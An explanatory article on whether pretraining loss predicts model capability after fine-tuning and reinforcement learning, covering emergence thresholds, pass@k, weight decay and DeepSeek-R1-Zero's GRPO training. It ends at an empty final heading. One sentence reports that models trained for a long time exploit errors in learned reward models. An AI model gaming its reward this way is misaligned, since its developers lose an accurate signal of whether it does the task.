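# Capabilities from post-training and reinforcement learning that pretraining loss does not predict

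## What pretraining loss measures and what post-training adds

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and code. In post-training, its developers train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and work through problems. Pretraining loss is the model's average error, after the first phase, when predicting text it did not train on, so lower is better. For some years, this loss was the best single guide to what a model could do. Since 2024, post-training has played a larger part, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has given models skills in mathematics and programming that their pretraining loss does not predict. Researchers now disagree about how much the loss predicts and whether it limits what post-training can achieve.

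### Loss, perplexity and the probability of an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a held-out text of T tokens, the pretraining loss is the average

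L = −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all T positions. Perplexity is the exponential of L, and so the same information on another scale. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among nine equally likely tokens. At a loss of 2.0 the figure is 7.4.

Anyone who puts a question to a model cares about something narrower, the probability of a good answer y to a prompt x. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write it as

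p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ(y|x))

where ℓ is the loss on the answer, summed over the answer's tokens. They give two reasons why ℓ does not follow from L. The pretraining loss averages over every document in the corpus, and some documents are much easier to predict than others. And if the corpus holds nothing like the question, ℓ depends on how the model generalises, which can vary with other things, such as its size.

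Some arithmetic shows how much an average can hide. Take two models whose losses differ by 0.01 nats per token, half a percent of a loss of 2. If the gap is the same at every token, then over a 500-token solution it adds up to 5 nats, and one model is e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as the other to write that exact solution. But the average does not say where the difference falls. It may lie entirely in names and dates, and then the two models write the solution equally often. It may also lie entirely in worked solutions. If these make up 1% of the held-out text, the gap on them is a full nat per token, and the average still reads 0.01. Within a solution the same problem returns on a smaller scale, because 5 nats spread over turns of phrase do little harm, while 5 nats on the one token that commits the solution to a method would cut its probability from 0.9 to 0.006. (The chance of a correct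 answer is also larger than the chance of any one text, since many differently worded solutions are correct.)

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this worry for the task of copying a string of bits. For a wide class of transformers (the architecture behind most language models), if a model copies some arbitrarily long string confidently, there must be other strings, a single bit different, that it copies wrongly. The loss on the wrong bit is large, but averaging divides it by the length of the string, so for long enough strings the loss on the failed copy is arbitrarily close to the loss on the successful one.

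Besides averaging, a second problem is that loss depends on both accuracy and confidence. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, gets 80% right, and always puts 90% on its chosen answer. Its loss is 0.54. A second model gets 85% right but always puts 99% on its choice. Its loss is higher, at 0.70, because confident mistakes add heavily to a logarithmic loss. Choosing by loss would therefore select the less accurate model. Veličković and colleagues looked for such cases by training a small transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every 100 steps. On new strings of the familiar lengths, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

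Something similar can happen within a single training run. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that their coverage, the probability they gave to good complete answers, could get worse while their fit to the training distribution kept improving. Researchers built these small tasks to expose a weakness, so the results show that loss can be misleading, but not how often it is in a large model on ordinary text.

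### The case for loss as a predictor

Loss looked far more dependable on ordinary benchmarks. Du and colleagues pretrained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). They trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. They trained the other three, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, school and professional examinations, and arithmetic word problems.

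Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same if their losses were similar. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. When scores were plotted against training compute instead, the models did not share a curve on most tasks. So once a model's loss was known, its size and the amount of training data added almost no information about its score.

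Four benchmarks showed a threshold instead. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across dozens of subjects, accuracy stayed at 25%, the score expected from guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, showed the same threshold, as did its Chinese translation and the Chinese examination C-Eval. Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which doesn't register gradual improvement until an answer changes from wrong to right. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They concluded that an ability is "emergent" if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

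Later discussion of this result often omits its conditions. All the models shared one corpus, one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and one architecture. Du and colleagues say that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, and changing the tokenizer also changes the loss, so the 2.2 threshold is specific to their set-up. They found a common curve within each of two outside model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but lacked the data to check the threshold in either. The evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the count of 30 models suggests. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on the four hard benchmarks, so the part of the curve below 2.2 comes from the three long runs.

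The most important condition is that they tested base models, which have had no post-training, and prompted them with at most a few examples. They mention earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss scored differently after fine-tuning, and note that instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Their finding that models with equal loss get equal scores is therefore about base models, which almost nobody now uses.

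### The stages after pretraining

The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI illustrate the later stages of training well because their developers published the data and checkpoints from each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues pretrained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Pretraining and the two shorter stages that complete the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

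Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. For the 32B model, the Olmo team made two runs of 100 billion tokens each, rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and merged the resulting weights. The base model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7. A further stage, which trained the model to handle long documents, lowered the score to 61.4. The team also included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. The phases therefore overlap, and a "base model" may already have been trained on a good deal of the kind of text that post-training uses.

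Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on written examples of the answers its developers want. The objective is nearly the same as in pretraining. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes both as a sum of log-probabilities, but in SFT the sum runs over the tokens of the answer, conditioned on the prompt. The main difference is the data. Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on about 2.25 million examples, most of them with long passages of step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

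Most of that reasoning came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two existing reasoning models, rather than from people. Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. In a stricter form, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. Distillation matters for any argument about pretraining loss because a student's new ability may come from the teacher's pretraining, which the student's own pretraining loss does not reflect.

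Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to imitate human judgements, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. The Olmo team found that more fine-tuning on answers from Qwen 3 32B, a stronger model, made their model worse, yet preference tuning on the same kind of answers helped when each was paired with a poor one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that work on verifiable problems often leaves out preference tuning.

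Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at problems instead of on example answers. A program checks the result of each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that when every problem has a clear programmatic check, developers don't need a reward model, whose errors could steer the training. The method only works where such a check exists and the model succeeds at least occasionally.

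Ettinger and colleagues report all the scores below, which come from one Olmo 3 base model with 32 billion parameters. The last column shows the scores after extending reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
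| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (examination knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The base model's loss is the same in every cell. IFBench scores nearly double from the first column to the last, while MMLU scores change by about a point, so how well a base model's loss predicts performance after post-training depends heavily on the ability being measured.

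### Counting attempts: pass@k

A single accuracy figure cannot tell a problem that a model never solves from one that it solves now and then. For this researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 87% in 100 and over 99% in 256. Whether the model appears able to solve the problem therefore depends on k, the number of attempts it is allowed.

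To get pass@k for a whole benchmark, one must compute it for each problem and then average. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 50%, one because it always solves half the problems and never the rest, the other because it solves every problem half the time. At k = 256, the first still scores 50% and the second nearly 100%. Using an estimated success rate in the formula also gives a result that is too low on average. The usual remedy, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is to draw n attempts, more than k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

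Pass@k figures depend on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied the attempts are. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. The figures also assume there is a way to recognise a correct attempt, such as a test suite for code. Lucky guesses can inflate them too. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right answer on about 23% of problems. For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) treats pass@k as an imperfect measure of what a base model can do, and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes.

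### Three claims about loss and post-training

The claim that pretraining loss no longer predicts capability may mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Let S(b, r) be the score of base model b after post-training recipe r.

The easiest claim to establish is that a single base model can end at many different scores, so that S changes with r while b stays fixed. The Olmo 3 table already shows this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports another example on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the model scored 80.2 after SFT, 85.8 after reinforcement learning was added, and 89.6 after a further round of DPO. The base model still affects the outcome. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that independent training runs from the same base tend to fix the same problems, and that these problems differ between bases. Loss could also still rank base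 models correctly. If a given recipe raised every base model's score by the same amount, scores could vary widely between recipes, but the base with the lowest loss would still score highest under each one.

A stronger claim is that loss can misrank base models, so that b₁ has lower loss than b₂ but S(b₁, r) < S(b₂, r) under the same recipe r. Testing this requires at least two base models, losses measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, and identical post-training. Comparisons between commercial models almost never meet these conditions because their makers change the base and the recipe together. Chen, Huang and colleagues cite several experiments in which the better next-token predictor did not end up as the better model.

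The last claim concerns whether the best score that any recipe could get from a base model rises as the model's pretraining loss falls. Misranking does not settle this, because the base model that scored lower under one recipe might have scored higher under another. A close fit between loss and results is suggestive but does not settle it either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pass@k followed pretraining loss along a smooth curve across 36 fine-tuned models, more closely at larger k, but those results came from one way of training and do not show the most that any could achieve. A single high-loss base model that reaches a high score refutes a proposed ceiling, but many models falling short would not confirm it, because their recipes may have been poor. The claim also needs a stated budget to be meaningful, because post-training with no limit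 on data or compute could simply repeat pretraining and do it better.

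## Supervised fine-tuning: when the model with the lower loss ends up worse

Supervised fine-tuning offers a clean test of whether pretraining loss can misrank base models, because researchers can train many models on exactly the same examples. Loss continues to predict scores after fine-tuning when the base models differ in size and length of training. But among models of the same size that differ in their training recipe (the data, objective and settings of the run), the one with the lower loss often ends up worse.

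### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

Du and colleagues found that base models answered MMLU questions no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked where such a threshold lies when a model is fine-tuned on the task instead of being shown a few examples in its prompt. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA V1 models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, separately on each of four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday situations) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

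Like the few-shot scores, the fine-tuned scores were flat at first and then rose as loss fell, but they began to rise at a higher loss. Some checkpoints that could only guess when prompted could therefore do the task after fine-tuning, and with more fine-tuning examples, even weaker checkpoints could too. Checkpoints of different sizes but equal loss also scored about the same after fine-tuning, so the common curve that Du and colleagues found for base models still held, at least within one model family trained on the same corpus.

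Snell and colleagues turned the pattern into a forecasting method. They modelled the score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B the score on the flat part, A the slope of the rise and E the loss at which the rise begins. The threshold E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted the constants using only the 3B checkpoints, all of which scored at or near chance when prompted. They then set D to the handful of examples in a prompt to predict the loss at which a base model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. On all four benchmarks, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which the 7B and 13B models crossed during training. When they left out the stronger 3B checkpoints, the method still worked on MMLU and GSM8K using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed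 to reach the threshold, and on the other two benchmarks with about half.

A margin of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats below that model's, which at this scale meant a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model that large to test the prediction.

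Their comparison of two corpora shows where the common curve breaks down. OpenLLaMA V2 differs from V1 only in its pretraining data. Because the two families' own losses are not comparable, Snell and colleagues measured both on C4, a public collection of web text. At equal C4 loss, the V2 models rose above chance first, on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Using a common test text therefore did not make loss a common scale of ability. (C4 is not a neutral text either, since a model's loss on it depends partly on how closely its own corpus resembles C4.)

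### What fine-tuning teaches

If a few hundred or a few thousand examples can move a threshold, some of what the base model lacked must have been easy to learn. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, provide good evidence about what it was. They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them at November 2023. From about that time, developers began to report adding instructions to their pretraining data, rewriting documents as questions and answers, or choosing data mixtures by their effect on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the newer models' lead with a regression:

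accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute, c is the threshold, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The lead became small and statistically insignificant. Older models gained much more than newer ones, often starting at chance and improving by double digits, which suggests that the newer models had already trained on plenty of similar material.

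Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap by giving a group of older models one pass through the same fine-tuning data. These models' lead over the originals was slightly larger than the newer models' lead had been, and it disappeared when both groups were fine-tuned further.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' most informative experiment changed only the form of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the text of each possible answer, so the model never has to choose a letter. Newer models showed no sign of an advantage over older ones when scored this way. When the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice, in the style of MMLU, the newer models scored higher, and fine-tuning all the models equally again removed the difference.

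Much of what the older models lacked was therefore familiarity with the multiple-choice format, in which a list of options follows the question and the reply should be one of them. Training on a hundred thousand questions from other benchmarks could hardly have taught them the law, medicine and history that MMLU covers. After fine-tuning, scores still rose with pretraining compute, as one would expect if knowledge came mostly from pretraining. This explanation is weaker for mathematics, because training on 600,000 problems can teach methods of solution as well as the form of an answer. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have produced. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with limited data, often failed to improve general ability.

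The same adjustment weakened the evidence that accuracy jumps suddenly at a threshold scale. As models trained more on the test task, the jumps gradually disappeared, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. A base model's low few-shot score may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format, and giving each model the same fine-tuning before comparing them produces a fairer ranking.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' regressions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores. But their largest model had a thousand times as many parameters as their smallest, and a good fit across such a range mostly reflects the difference between large and small models. A regression that fits this well can still rank models of the same size poorly. Developers need to rank such models whenever they have a fixed budget and must choose between two data mixtures or two learning rates.

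### Fifty models of one size

Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied the second problem in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They pretrained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, changing factors such as the pretraining objective and the data mixture, and fine-tuned them on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, they tested whether a measurement made before fine-tuning could identify the model that would score higher afterwards.

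On commonsense tasks, choosing the model with the lower perplexity was wrong for 69.4% of model pairs, compared with 50% for choosing at random. The best single alternative, another measurement of the base model, was wrong for 31.3%.

An uninformative measurement would have an error rate near 50%. Perplexity's error rate of 69.4% means it was quite informative, but in the wrong direction. Ignoring ties, always choosing the model with the *higher* perplexity would have been wrong for only 30.6% of pairs, slightly fewer than the best alternative. That rule would not work in general, since it would choose a model with random weights over any trained model. But the reversal suggests that some feature of these 50 models both raised their perplexity and improved their results after fine-tuning.

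The pretraining objective is an obvious candidate. Ordinary perplexity is causal, meaning that it measures how well a model predicts each token from only the preceding ones. A model that spends part of its pretraining on another objective, such as filling gaps in the middle of a passage, gets less practice at this and may have a higher causal perplexity regardless of what else it has learned. If that objective also prepares models well for commonsense tasks, every comparison between such a model and a purely causal one will tend to make perplexity look like a worse predictor. The number of pairs also overstates the strength of the evidence, because each model appears in 49 of them.

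Six of the variants differ only in their data, which gives 15 pairs that avoid this problem. Zeng and colleagues do not report an error rate for these pairs, but by a rough count from their published scores, the model with lower perplexity is the better commonsense model in about five of them. That is an error rate of about two-thirds, close to the overall figure, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. If perplexity were unrelated to the final scores, it would still do this badly or worse nearly a quarter of the time. The subset therefore does not support using perplexity to choose data, but it is too small to show that lower perplexity predicts worse scores.

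### Higher loss, better result

A stronger test changes one setting and leaves the objective and data alone. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, did this with weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly throughout training. At each step the optimiser first adjusts a weight θ to reduce the loss, giving θ′, and then subtracts a small part of the original weight:

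θ_new = θ′ − γλθ

where γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Many developers set λ to 0.1. With the peak learning rate that Han and colleagues used for their OLMo-2 models, 0.0004, this removes 0.004% of each weight per step. A weight that received no other updates would fall to about 37% of its value in 25,000 steps. With λ at 1.0 the same decline would take 2,500 steps, in a run that lasted about 100,000 at its longest. Strong weight decay thus erodes whatever the training data do not keep reinforcing.

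Han and colleagues studied five groups of models. Three used the Llama 2 architecture, with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, and two used OLMo-2-1B, which despite its name has about 1.5 billion. The models within each group differed only in weight decay. Han and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six that require step-by-step reasoning in subjects from mathematics to medicine, five on language and common sense, and one on safety.

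The reversal was clearest in the OLMo-2-1B models that trained longest, on 210 billion tokens. The third column of the table gives average accuracy on five language and commonsense benchmarks before fine-tuning. The last column gives the three models' ranking on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Order after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
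| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | Third |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | First |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | Second |

The model with the lowest loss came last after fine-tuning. The gap between 2.6088 and 2.6208 might be due to chance, but a loss of 2.7064 is almost 0.1 nats above the lowest, or about 10% in perplexity. The model with that loss also scored five points lower on the benchmarks before fine-tuning, yet it overtook the model with the standard setting once both had trained on the same reasoning examples.

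This comparison meets the conditions for a test of misranking, but Han and colleagues trained only the second and third models themselves. They took the first from an earlier project by Bordt and Pawelczyk, so the result depends on the two projects having matched everything except weight decay.

They report cases of the reversal in three of the five groups, including the two smaller Llama 2 groups, where a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest loss but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning. In the 4B group, the largest, 1.0 gave both the lowest loss and the best results, though they tried only three values. Within a group, lower loss still tended to go with better results, but each correlation is based on at most ten models, and in one check, leaving out a single model could change the sign.

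Han and colleagues have shown that loss can misrank base models, which is the second of the three claims about loss and post-training. Their evidence covers supervised fine-tuning of models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The higher-loss model's advantage may not last through the rest of post-training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports that high scores after SFT do not reliably predict the gains from later reinforcement learning.

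### How readily the weights adapt

Han and colleagues explain their result by plasticity, a model's ability to learn new tasks through further training. Pretraining loss does not measure how much the weights would have to change for the model to learn a new task, or how much would go wrong during that training.

They found several differences inside the models that might matter for fine-tuning. In models trained with stronger weight decay, a linear classifier applied to the activations could more accurately separate positive from negative film reviews, and one news topic from another. Fine-tuning may be easier when such distinctions are already easy to detect in the activations, because it can refine them instead of creating them. Across the models, the classifier's accuracy correlated strongly with the score after fine-tuning.

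Weight decay also reduced the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens in a passage influence one another, roughly halving it at a setting of 1.0. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. Han and colleagues conjecture that the lower rank keeps a model from fitting accidental details of the pretraining corpus. Consistent with this, the gap between loss on training text and on new text shrank steadily as weight decay increased.

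Han and colleagues have causal evidence that weight decay improves results after fine-tuning, but not that any of these properties explains the improvement. Changing weight decay altered all the properties together, and the paper describes the mechanisms as correlational.

Another possible explanation is that the model pretrained with weaker weight decay just needs a higher learning rate in fine-tuning. Weight decay makes weights smaller, and the optimiser's steps during fine-tuning are roughly the same size whatever the size of the weights, so the same fine-tuning run may change a model with smaller weights proportionally more. Han and colleagues found evidence against this explanation when they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning, because models pretrained with stronger weight decay still did better. But they ran this check on the OLMo-2-1B models with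 the shorter training, not on those in the table.

Some of the models that learned new tasks best also lost more of their earlier ability on the language and commonsense benchmarks, so a developer who wants one model to do many things may not prefer the base model that adapts most readily.

### Longer pretraining

Training length also complicates the choice. For a fixed compute budget, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives roughly the lowest loss. Developers usually train on many more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large model with the same loss. Olmo 3's 32B model, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this practice overtraining, even though the loss is still falling.

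Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B at 20 and 140 tokens per parameter. In the shorter runs, a weight decay of 0.6 gave the lowest loss and 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning, so raising it from the standard 0.1 at first improved both. In the longer runs, 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning but the standard 0.1 gave the lowest loss, so a developer tuning by loss alone would have no reason to raise weight decay.

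This does not show that longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune. Showing that would require fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in the same recipe and finding that the later ones ended up worse. Snell and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence. A 3B model needs more tokens per parameter than a 13B model to reach the same loss, yet at equal loss the two scored about the same after fine-tuning. Some of the 3B checkpoints had taken about 10²² arithmetic operations to train. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, they had been trained on roughly 150 to 200 tokens per parameter, at least as many as Han and colleagues' longer runs.

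Long training therefore did not bring a large penalty in that range. Snell and colleagues could still have missed a drop of a few points, since they were looking for where a threshold lay, not for small differences between models. Han and colleagues think that for very large models or much longer runs, the benefit of a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of plasticity.

### Changing the scale and changing the recipe

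A simple model reconciles these findings. Suppose that a base model's score after some fixed fine-tuning is

S = a − βL + u

where L is its pretraining loss, β the number of points that each nat is worth, and u whatever the pretraining recipe contributes apart from its effect on loss. The model with the lower loss wins unless the other model's advantage in u is larger than β times the difference in loss.

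When researchers change only the scale, u stays nearly constant while the loss changes a lot. This was the case in OpenLLaMA V1, where loss was a good guide to the ranking of checkpoints. When they fix the scale and change the recipe, the losses may differ by only a few hundredths of a nat while u varies freely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lowering the loss by 0.1 nats adds 5 points and that u varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 3 points. If two models are 0.5 nats apart, the loss gap accounts for 25 points, and the model with the lower loss will almost always be better. If they are 0.01 nats apart, the gap accounts for half a point, and the model with the lower loss will be worse about 45% of the time.

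If u is unrelated to loss, the error rate can approach 50% but not exceed it. Zeng and colleagues' error rate of 69.4% therefore requires recipe choices that both raise the loss and improve u. Weight decay did this in Han and colleagues' longer runs, and the choice of objective may have done it among the 50 variants. In such cases, measuring loss more precisely would not help a developer, because selecting for low loss would favour the recipes that prepare a model less well for fine-tuning.

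## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a fixed base model

Han and colleagues varied the base model and kept the post-training fixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented large example of the opposite experiment, which varies the post-training of a single base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pretraining had already ended, so the pretraining loss was the same for both scores.

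In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* had reported a similar gain for o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, and 83% when its final answer was the most common of 64 attempts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved about 12%. OpenAI also showed that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, with the compute used for each answer. But OpenAI gave far less detail than DeepSeek. It did not name the base model, the algorithm or the training problems, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. Outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from a better base model.

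### One base model, three sets of scores

DeepSeek published most of what OpenAI had withheld. The details are in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and in the long supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The DeepSeek team skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step, because they suspected that human-written solutions would limit the strategies the model could discover.

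The training problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could check. The reward had two equally weighted parts, both set by fixed rules. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer, or if the code passed its tests, and 0 otherwise. The model earned the format reward by placing its reasoning and answer between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. The team avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had found that a model trained for a long time tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

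At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. By the end of training, it scored 77.9% on AIME with single attempts and 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. Its accuracy on the hardest problems (level 5) in MATH, an older competition set, rose from about 55% to 90%. Its average response grew longer throughout training.

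The run occupied 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that cost $202,000, not counting earlier experiments on smaller models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so the reinforcement learning cost roughly 3% as much as the base. (To match the gain from reasoning training by pretraining alone would take far more compute, though Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls its estimates of how much "highly uncertain".)

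DeepSeek had also made an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base, using supervised fine-tuning and different reinforcement learning. The table compares the base model, R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3. The base model's AIME score is from the start of R1-Zero's training, and a dash means DeepSeek gives no score.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
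| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| MMLU (examination knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | – | 70.0 | 24.7 |

V3 and R1-Zero have the same pretraining loss, but R1-Zero scores 39 points higher than V3 on AIME and 40 points lower on IFEval. No measurement of the base model alone could have predicted both models' scores. R1-Zero scores lower on IFEval than even its base model, as one would expect from training that rewarded little besides correct answers. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore added several training stages, including supervised fine-tuning, to build its released model, R1.

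### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network, often as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward, and then compare each attempt's reward with that estimate. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem as the estimate.

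For each problem, the model first writes a group of G attempts, and a program gives each a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Finally, it adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of eight attempts in a group is correct and only the accuracy reward is counted, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong attempt gets −0.125/0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero. If seven attempts were correct instead, each would get about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65, so the rarer outcome in a group always has the larger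 effect per attempt.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Two terms keep the model from changing too fast. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

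The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a correct attempt more likely brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by 20%. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it started.

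### Where the base model sets the starting point

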